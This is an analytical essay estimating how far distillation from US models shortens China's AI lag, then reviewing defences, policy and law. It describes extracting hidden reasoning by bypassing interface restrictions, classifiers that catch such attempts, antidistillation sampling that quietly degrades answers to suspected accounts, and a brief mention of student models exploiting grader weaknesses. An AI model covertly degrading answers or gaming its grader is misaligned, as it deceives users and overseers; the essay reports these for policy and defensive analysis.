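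In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), published four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that distillation is becoming more important. He accepts that it doesn't explain all of the Chinese labs' success. But he thinks reinforcement learning has increased their advantage, because they can use US models as teachers instead of building every training environment from scratch.

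Lambert replied that labs don't use distillation this way. In his view, it matters mainly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, where it starts teaching the model skills it lacks. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US labs are far ahead. A lab that is behind could collect frontier-model answers to similar problems, fine-tune on them, and then start the long process of generating more data and running reinforcement learning. He expects distillation's share of final performance to keep falling as reinforcement learning's share grows.

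Much of the disagreement is about whether a rival's model can usefully grade the student's attempts. Lambert calls graders in reinforcement learning "messy" and says labs couldn't afford to use a model like Claude Fable 5 as one.

The first objection has some support. Guo and colleagues avoided model graders for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, the student learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. For general tasks, they used rewards based on model preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they found that using them for longer could lead to the same problem.

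But those graders were weak by 2026 standards, and later projects have had more success. DeepSeek trained V4 to grade its own answers, and Autodata improved a small legal model with Kimi K2.6 as the grader. These graders were the lab's own model and an open-weight one, which weakens the claim that Chinese labs need US models as graders.

The cost objection is weaker. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). If Fable read 10,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the bill would be about $670,000, more than twice the $294,000 that Taboga gives for the compute used in R1's reinforcement learning. If each attempt were an agent session of 91,000 tokens, the bill would be about $5 million. Both bills are large compared with R1's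 training, but a leading Chinese lab could pay them.

Access is probably a bigger obstacle, because the lab would have to make millions of grading requests through accounts that the provider is trying to close. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have covered less than 3 percent of R1-Zero's attempts.

The evidence mostly favours Lambert on how labs use distillation. Thompson's view is better supported on tasks. The campaigns that Anthropic reported also targeted tasks, and a lab can reuse them more easily than grades.

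There is less evidence on whether distillation's share is falling. Lambert argues from changes in training and gives no measurements, and in October Taboga still described the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

A model could also depend heavily on a rival's answers even if they contribute little to its final score. Suppose a model solves a new kind of task in 0.1 percent of attempts, fine-tuning on a rival's answers raises this to 5 percent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 80 percent. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the gain, but it would have started very slowly without the rival's answers, because 64 attempts at a task would have had a 6 percent chance of including a success instead of 96 percent.

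Thompson quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who similarly argue that distillation may be a small part of a Chinese model's total capability but still a meaningful part of its lead over American open models.

A follower can also get those first successes by starting with easier versions of the task, sampling many more attempts, hiring experts to write examples, or using an open-weight teacher. A rival's model therefore saves the most time in fields where the rival is far ahead and no open model performs well. It probably saves much less in maths and ordinary coding, where open models are already strong.

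Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they were trained on Claude's outputs. He adds that such data is very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens, which labs get by bypassing the interface's restrictions. A model could also learn to call itself Claude from Claude's answers on the web, so the name alone is weak evidence of how much a lab copied.

### Benchmark scores and general ability

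A distilled model might do well on public tests but be worse in general, because its developer chooses which skills to distil and can choose the ones that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be more prone to this. It points to OpenAI's mini models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones. They often do worse when a task needs a lot of factual recall, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

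A good check is to test models on questions written after their training ended. Guo and colleagues did this for R1 with one of the two 2025 AIME exams. R1 solved 75 percent of the problems, down from 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, while OpenAI's o1 rose from 79.2 to 80 percent. The exam has only 15 problems, so R1's drop is less than one problem.

The scores of R1's students may have dropped further. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 55.5 percent of AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests, but the OpenThoughts results imply a score of about 38 percent on AIME 2025. At first sight, the student learned to solve familiar problems without gaining all of the teacher's general skill.

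That conclusion is premature because the two teams ran their tests differently. On GPQA Diamond, where the questions were the same, DeepSeek reported 49.1 percent for this student, while the OpenThoughts results imply about 33 percent. The testing method can therefore change the score by almost as much as the apparent drop on new questions. Models with middling scores also tend to lose more points when a test gets slightly harder. If AIME 2025 was just hard enough to lower R1's score from 79.8 to 75 percent, the formula behind the ECI would predict that the student's score would fall from 55.5 to about 49 percent.

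Comparisons between countries are no clearer. On one set of scores, mostly from Artificial Analysis, seven Chinese models lost an average of 14 points between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, while 12 US and European models lost 4.5. But in tests by another company, Vals AI, both groups' scores fell by about 11 percent in relative terms. Results also varied widely within each group. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B lost only 2 points, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 15 to 6 percent.

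Even a real difference on new or private tests could have several causes besides distillation:

- Copies or close variants of old test questions may be in the pre-training data.
- A lab may build its reinforcement learning tasks to resemble well-known benchmarks.
- A smaller model, or one with less varied training, may know less outside the areas that public tests cover.

All of these could also explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth to 12th when Artificial Analysis added harder and more private tests. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train two copies of the same base model on the same questions, one on a teacher's answers and the other by reinforcement learning, and compare them on newly written problems. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models come close to this design, but DeepSeek published only public benchmark scores for them.

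## How much of the gap between the US and China distillation closes

Training on the outputs of US models has probably shortened China's lag by one to five months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and a comment under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) puts its ECI at 162. The first US model to score higher, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out six months earlier. Without distillation, the lag might therefore be seven to eleven months.

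That range is rough, and nobody outside the labs can measure the effect directly. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, has complained that few of the estimates in this debate are quantitative.

### The counterfactual

The question is how large the gap would be if Chinese labs had never trained on US models' outputs. Distillation's contribution is the difference between that imagined gap and the real one:

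$$\text{months closed} = \text{lag without distillation} - \text{lag with distillation}$$

Benchmarks give only the last term. The other is hard to estimate because it depends on what the labs would have done without distillation. US labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for worked solutions written by human experts. A Chinese lab that collects solutions from Claude gets a cheaper and faster substitute. Without Claude, it would use other sources, such as domestic experts or an open-weight teacher. Distillation should get credit only for its advantage over the best of these.

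That advantage may have been large so far. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and found no full-fledged industry supplying them with data. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and given up because the quality was poor. Xu thinks China could build such an industry fairly easily if there were demand for it.

The answer also depends on which outputs count. The web contains many ChatGPT answers, and Chinese labs train on each other's outputs, so a lab can train on outputs from US models without deliberately collecting them. The estimates below cover only deliberate collection. Removing the indirect exposure as well would be a very different scenario.

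### What else moves the gap

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived ones. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part includes distillation, but also smuggled chips, training environments bought from US suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from the US, and the help that Chinese engineers get from US models in their daily work. Even if most Chinese progress depended on the US, distillation could be a small part of it.

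In *Open models recap*, Lambert says Chinese labs' use of restricted chips, including chips in countries such as Malaysia, increased massively in the six to nine months before July 2026. His guest, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, adds that domestic Chinese chips are becoming available. Meituan says it trained its LongCat model entirely on them. Chinese labs also have far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research.

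Chinese labs may also get more capability out of each dollar. In February, Interconnects described them as at most slightly more efficient than Western labs. By July, Lambert was starting to think they were more efficient, perhaps because of lower pay, subsidies or better-trained researchers. A Kimi engineer offered him a simpler explanation, that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier.

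祁 credits most of the past two years' progress to better algorithms, architectures and efficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, likewise told the World Economic Forum that scarce computing power had forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency. But Kimi K3's reported 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 took about a year, and US labs improve their methods too, so the gain may only have kept Moonshot level with them.

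Openly released models also help close the gap. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to some people in the field, DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese labs close the remaining gap through post-training. This can't fully explain Kimi K3, which is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and scores well partly for that reason. thezvi doubts that K3 performs very differently in practice from what you would expect of any Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

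### Epoch AI's analysis of labs with less computing power

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

A technique offsets a disadvantage in computing power only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both double their efficiency, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI applied this test to three strategies.

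A follower could try to invent better methods faster than the leader, but Epoch AI concludes that leaders are more likely to have the advantage in this. Scarcity does encourage invention, and DeepSeek has developed widely admired techniques for attention and reinforcement learning. But researchers need computing power to test ideas, and AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs. US labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

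A follower could instead copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

However, leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their methods and weights. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out what works, even with published ideas to draw on.

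Distillation passes the test most clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's evidence for its size is patchy:

| Evidence | What the student saved | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on R1's answers | Several times less pre-training compute on a science test, and hundreds of times less or more on a maths test | The saving depends heavily on the test |
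| Olmo 3 | Six times fewer training tokens than the best open models of its size | Distillation was only one part of the recipe |
| OpenAI's mini models | Perhaps several times fewer parameters | The sizes are guesses from how fast the models run |

Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that distillation is equivalent to having several times more compute. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, except in narrow skills.

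A threefold multiplier seems reasonable for small models, but it may be too generous for a flagship. A small student saves computing power partly because it packs a large model's skills into fewer parameters. scaling01 estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have about 1.5 trillion parameters each, roughly half as many as Kimi K3, so Moonshot could not have saved computing power this way if those were its teachers. Three is probably near the top of the plausible range for a flagship, and 1.5 is a reasonable lower figure to try.

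### Converting a multiplier into months

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. A follower with a fraction $1/D$ of it is at the level the leader had reached $t$ years earlier, where $g^t = D$. Its lag in months is:

$$\text{lag} = 12\,\frac{\ln D}{\ln g}$$

A compute multiplier of $m$ reduces the disadvantage from $D$ to $D/m$, so it shortens the lag by:

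$$\text{months closed} = 12\,\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

If each year computing power grew fourfold and methods became three times as efficient, $g$ would be 12. A tenfold disadvantage would then mean a lag of about 11 months. A threefold multiplier would cut that by about 5 months, to about 6, which happens to match the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Progress may now be faster than that, since METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If $g = 12$ was right for the earlier period, doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, giving $g = 12 × 12 = 144$. The table also includes a slower pace.

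| Yearly growth in effective compute ($g$) | Lag from a tenfold disadvantage | Months closed if $m = 3$ | Months closed if $m = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.4 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 144 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The estimate of one to five months comes from the last two rows. A threefold multiplier corresponds to about 3 to 6 ECI points and a 1.5-fold multiplier to about 1 to 2, and the frontier gains 14 points a year. The median generation step at a US lab was 2.8 points, so distillation closes roughly half a step to two steps.

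The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and in the same way for both sides. It also assumes steady growth and a multiplier that is the same for all skills, although the R1 experiments show that it varies by skill. The multiplier $m$ must be the follower's net advantage, because US labs train on synthetic data from their own models. If that doubles their efficiency and training on a rival's outputs triples the follower's, $m$ is 1.5.

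### Working backwards from the measured lag

The same formula gives the total help Chinese labs must be getting from all sources. At $g = 12$, a six-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of $12^{0.5}$, or about 3.5 times. If the disadvantage in computing power is tenfold, this help must make up the remaining factor of 2.9.

The result depends on the ratio of US to Chinese computing power, which is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much as China, but that a leading US lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI's tenfold figure compares Anthropic with two of the smaller Chinese developers, which may explain much of the difference between its figure and Parrack's 3.5.

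| Yearly growth in effective compute ($g$) | Total offset needed if the disadvantage is 10 times | Total offset needed if it is 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 144 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A figure above 1 means Chinese labs get more capability out of their chips than US labs do, and a figure below 1 means they get less. On some plausible assumptions, then, the chips alone explain the lag without any offset.

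That still wouldn't show that distillation is useless, because a threefold gain from it could cancel out a threefold loss from weaker methods or less experience, for a net factor of 1. The measured lag can't separate the two effects, and SCSP takes the same view of benchmark data in general.

Parrack converts computing power into research speed instead of months. Not all experiments speed up when a lab adds chips, so a 3.5-fold advantage in computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On this model, the US lead should keep growing unless something helps the follower keep up. The gap on the ECI has fluctuated since early 2025 rather than growing steadily, so Chinese labs are probably getting such help. It could come from distillation, but also from published research and the relative ease of following a path that someone else has found.

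### The main positions

Anthropic has said that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its argument that distillation saves time and money is plausible for a single skill, but the company has not published an estimate for whole models.

Interconnects doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, and doubts that its effect will be easy to measure as a time gap. It points out that adding a teacher model's outputs to a training pipeline is itself a research problem. Reinforcement learning also has bottlenecks that a rival model's outputs can't remove, such as the need for varied practice environments, reliable checks and stable large-scale training.

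Interconnects' *The distillation panic* does allow that distillation has some effect, since it says that stopping labs that hack or jailbreak APIs is important for maintaining the US lead. Its position is closer to Anthropic's than it sounds. If distillation has cut China's lag from eight months to six, Anthropic can fairly call that significant even if other factors explain most of how China keeps up, as Interconnects argues.

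thezvi takes a middle view of Kimi K3: distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story and "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He also notes that Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little. Proof that a lab distils is therefore weak evidence that distillation matters much.

When the White House accused Moonshot of distillation in July, even the evidence was disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In their September advisory, US agencies repeated the accusation but didn't say how much any teacher model had contributed.

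### What the gap would be if the US slowed down

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the present lag is the wrong number for anyone considering a US slowdown. What matters then is how fast Chinese labs would continue without a moving frontier to learn from. They single out distillation among the US-derived sources because it plausibly has a significant influence and is relatively easy to fix.

The share of Chinese progress that comes from distillation affects how soon China would catch up if US labs stopped making progress. Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose Chinese labs are gaining 14 points a year when US progress stops. If all of their progress is homegrown, they catch up in about 10 months. If half of it depends on new US models and disappears, they take about 21 months. The true figure would be in between, because Chinese labs could keep learning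 from existing US models for a while.

The essay *America First* speculates that if Chinese progress depends heavily on US models, a slowdown agreed among US companies might slow both countries without a treaty. It proposes a new statistic, the proportion of each non-US release that derives from the public capabilities of US models.

Nobody publishes an estimate of how much distillation narrows the gap between the US and China. A lab could make one by training the same model with and without data from a rival's model, but it would have little reason to release the result. Outsiders have to rely on indirect tests.

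### Comparing pre-training with post-training

A rival model's outputs help mainly in the later stages of training, so if distillation closes much of the gap, Chinese models should be further behind in pre-training than they are overall.

Kimi K3 seems to fit this pattern. thezvi quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model's pre-training is about eight months behind. Greenblatt tested how well it does mathematics without writing out its reasoning, which mostly measures pre-training. thezvi's own median guess for the whole model is six months behind, with a minimum of four.

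The difference of two to four months is the most direct estimate available of how much K3 gains after pre-training. At $g = 12$, it corresponds to a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.3. It includes everything that Moonshot did well in post-training, including its own reinforcement learning, so distillation's share should be smaller. But synthetic text from US models may also have improved the pre-training, which this comparison would miss. The estimate of eight months is one researcher's judgement about one model.

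### Faster Chinese progress since autumn 2025

scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration that might show when large-scale distillation began. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than US labs since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power.

One possible reason was that US scores are closer to the index's maximum of 100, where further gains are harder. scaling01 corrected for this, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement. But several other explanations remain:

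- Catching up is easier than finding new capabilities.
- The tests in the index are well known and suit reinforcement learning, so labs can aim at them.
- Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, and picking them out exaggerates the trend.
- The period may simply have been a lucky one.

More chips may also explain the acceleration, since Lambert dates the large increase in computing power abroad to roughly October 2025 to January 2026. But the US agencies date DeepSeek's use of US models to late 2024, well before the acceleration.

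The pattern is also much weaker on the ECI, where scaling01's trends show no convergence between the two countries. If distillation had sharply raised general ability in autumn 2025, both indices should show it. The acceleration is better evidence that Chinese labs improved at coding and agent tasks, though it doesn't show why.

### Release dates

Release dates can rule out particular models as teachers. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, but even the faster copying schedule worked out earlier takes 51 days.

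On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored above Opus 4.8. If the 51 days are about right, K3 beat every model that Moonshot had time to copy, so imitation alone can't explain its score. On the ECI, K3 scored below GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been available for 84 days, long enough for Moonshot to copy it. The Artificial Analysis result therefore looks like evidence of independent progress, but the ECI result does not.

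The 51-day figure is also uncertain. thezvi thinks the distillation probably came largely from Fable. Lambert says Chinese labs used to release a model within about a week of finishing its reinforcement learning, so a lab could conceivably have rushed through a final round of training on Fable's outputs.

### Skills that the teacher refuses to show

US models often refuse requests to find or exploit security flaws, which makes those skills harder to distil. If Chinese labs depended heavily on distillation, their models should be unusually weak at hacking compared with ordinary coding.

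Early reports on Kimi K3 pointed that way. A security researcher quoted by thezvi found that it did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security benchmarks, despite its strength in general coding. But another private test put it about level with GPT-5.5.

The White House said in April 2026 that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Its successor, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months in cybersecurity, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag.

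That is modest evidence against a very large role for distillation. The overlap between hacking and coding weakens it, because a model that learns from Claude how to read and debug code also gets better at finding flaws in code.

### Independent labs and labs with a parent company

According to Xu, independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax lack data, so they distil to fill the gap quickly. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, can use data from their parents' other businesses and need distillation less. If that is right, comparing the two groups could also show how much distillation helps.

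The first three labs Anthropic accused of distillation were all independent, but the campaign it attributed to Alibaba-linked operators in June was larger than those three labs' campaigns combined. Xu had allowed that big companies' labs might distil too, but after that accusation Alibaba can't serve as an example of a lab that hardly distils.

The number of exchanges can be compared with the scores directly:

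| Lab | Type | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Best ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Independent | Over 0.15 million | 155.2 |
| Moonshot | Independent | Over 3.4 million | 157.3 |
| MiniMax | Independent | Over 13 million | 147.8 |
| Alibaba | Part of a large company | Over 28.8 million | 156.4 |

The labs that had the most exchanges with Claude don't have the best models. MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek but scored 7 points lower. Whatever MiniMax gained from Claude didn't outweigh differences in computing power, talent and model size.

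Four labs are too few to estimate an effect, and the counts leave out undetected use and every US model except Claude. The labs that most need distillation may also use it the most, which would make it look less useful than it is. The comparison is still evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a Chinese lab's position depends mainly on how much it distils.

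## What restricting access to frontier models would change

If US developers could stop all unauthorised distillation, China's lag would probably grow by a few months, and the effect would take several months to appear. Developers strengthened their technical defences a lot in 2026, while Congress was still debating legislation. Chinese labs have substitutes for US models, but none fully replaces a teacher model stronger than their own models.

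### Checking accounts and traffic

The simplest defence is to refuse service to customers who are not who they claim to be. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies look for unusual prompts and networks of accounts, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. Individual accounts can look innocent. Those Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, so a provider has to spot what thousands of accounts have in common.

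In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data that distillers collect. 许's news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation") adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started.

The remaining 1 to 10 percent could still let a lab teach its model a narrow skill, though the lab would struggle to build most of a fine-tuning set this way. Of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case, that share would be 0.29 to 2.9 million. At 1,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 0.3 to 2.9 billion tokens, less than the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train its small R1 students. But even 0.29 million exchanges is about 27 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project.

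These defences cost the provider money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Fable 5's prices, each trillion would be worth $10 million to $50 million. By comparison, the exchanges in Anthropic's February and June accusations total only 1.1 trillion tokens, even at a high estimate of 25,000 tokens per exchange. Either distillers were trying to collect far more than those accusations covered, or most of the refused tokens were repeated conversation history.

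A provider can also put a statistical watermark in its text, a pattern of word choices that readers don't notice but a program can detect. The watermark could help show that a rival trained on the text, which is the hardest thing to establish in the current accusations, but it doesn't prevent the training.

### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the most valuable part of the output for a distiller. 许 reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. OpenAI also found that students did better with full reasoning than with summaries in coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

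Summaries therefore make worse training data, but a score of 71.8 percent shows that they don't make a student useless. Providers had already hidden most full traces. The newer work is about keeping them hidden:

- Anthropic no longer lets API accounts created after 31 August 2026 edit the record of a conversation with its newest models, and its older models can't read the newer ones' reasoning.
- Both companies use classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to get the reasoning out.
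- Anthropic gives accounts that keep trying tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Blocking extraction attempts also blocks some ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day could therefore lose up to ten of them and still be charged for them. If one request in 1,000 were a real extraction attempt, up to half of all blocked requests would come from innocent customers.

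O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has gone wrong, so hiding it could keep a user from stopping the agent before it does damage. That is a real drawback for anyone who runs agents unattended. The provider can still read the full trace, but the customer has to rely on the provider to notice the problem.

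### Altering outputs so that they teach badly

Instead of refusing a suspicious request, a provider can answer it with text that is useful to read but poor to train on. The best-studied method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. Normally a model picks each token according to its own probabilities $p(v)$. This method shifts them towards tokens that would harm a student:

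$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}\, e^{\lambda h(v)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and $h(v)$ is an estimate of how much worse a student would become by training on token $v$. The provider gets this estimate from its own small stand-in student. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate affects sampling, and at $\lambda = 0$ the model samples as usual.

Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.7 to a helpful next token and 0.3 to one that would mislead a student. If $T = 1$ and $\lambda h$ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54. A single answer may still be correct, but a student trained on thousands of these answers learns misleading patterns.

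These defenses also make the teacher worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) summarises results on a set of school maths problems, where the student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy and the teacher lost 20 percent. This was a much better trade-off than simply making the teacher's output more random. The teacher had only 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion, so the ratio may be different for a frontier model.

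A 20 percent loss is far too much to impose on everyone. A model that scores 90 percent on ARC-AGI would fall to 72 percent. That drop is equivalent to about 6 ECI points, more than the gap between the US and China in July 2026. The method makes sense only for accounts that the provider already suspects, and the US agencies recommend it for those accounts. An innocent customer who comes under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it, which seems harder to justify than an open refusal.

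Some providers already use milder measures. Libon and colleagues describe leaked source code showing that Anthropic's Claude Code added made-up tool definitions to some sessions and summarised the reasoning between tool calls.

All of these defences have weaknesses, and Libon and colleagues show that a defence that looks effective against a simple attacker may be much less effective against a slightly more capable one.

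### Limiting who gets the model

The most complete defence against copying is not to sell the model, or to sell it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A model's owner can still use it privately as a teacher model, so this restriction also widens the gap between labs.

Governments can also limit access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the US, access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

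Concern about hacking, rather than distillation, reportedly prompted the order. But the order shows how blunt a ban by nationality is when the provider can't verify nationality. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the case "the Fable precedent", so Claude Fable 5 was probably one of the two models. If so, Moonshot had even less than 37 days to learn from it before announcing Kimi K3.

### The policy record to December 2026

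In NSTM-4, a memorandum issued in April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy treats foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. The office also considers existing computer fraud and trade secret laws inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises concerns that it could hinder innovation") (何, 2026). The State Department sent its diplomats a cable about distillation.

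The memorandum doesn't condemn the technique as such. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which two Republican representatives introduced on 15 April. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities are extracting the capabilities of closed US models and publish a list of them. The government could then sanction these entities or put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies that face export restrictions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031.

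| Bill | Introduced or announced | What it would do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | 15 April 2026 | Create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | 23 July 2026 | Let AI companies share information about distillation and other threats | Introduced in both chambers |
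| AI Cyber Defense Act | 22 October 2026 | Have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance | House bill with sponsors from both parties |

On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the first of these. Five days later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) still recommended that the US share threat information and penalize illicit extraction.

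The executive branch had been cautious too. As of mid-October, it had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since early 2025 for other reasons, but US agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, so a listing alone evidently doesn't prevent distillation.

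### Sharing information between labs

One lab's defences do little good if a distiller can switch to another lab's model of similar strength. Anthropic gave this as its reason for publishing its methods, and the US agencies want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

Companies worry that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, could apply if they share information with each other. Just Security uses distillation as its example of how that fear prevents useful cooperation. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members don't include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or any start-ups.

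The Collaboration Act would give companies limited protection. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says companies could share threat information and help each other, but would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill.

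Sharing information about fraudulent accounts between companies is probably the most useful of the proposals. The accounts are easier to recognise when several companies can compare them, and the sharing puts hardly any burden on honest customers.

### Whether distillation breaks the law

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews several possible grounds for action under US law and finds most of them weak.

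| Legal basis | Can it reach distillation? |
|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, where it breaks the terms of service, though the terms differ and change often |
| Copyright | Probably not, because a model can't be an author and distillation doesn't copy the software |
| Patents | Probably not, because imitating outputs doesn't copy a patented method |
| Trade secrets | Doubtful, because any customer can see ordinary outputs |
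| Computer fraud law | Possibly, where someone evades a block or uses a false identity |
| Export control | It can limit who may use a model, as the June 2026 order did |

The obvious claim is breach of contract, but it is difficult to sue a Chinese lab that signed up through a reseller under a false name. Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more promising. The Supreme Court interpreted the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking the terms of service is generally not enough to violate it, but regaining access after the provider has closed an account might be.

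The trade secret argument may have become stronger since Sokhansanj wrote in July. He said the case would be different if distillers could obtain full, non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. In October, Anthropic said it had cut the amount of reasoning data distillers extracted, which implies they had been getting some. No court has yet decided whether that makes a difference.

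### China's response and the chip rule

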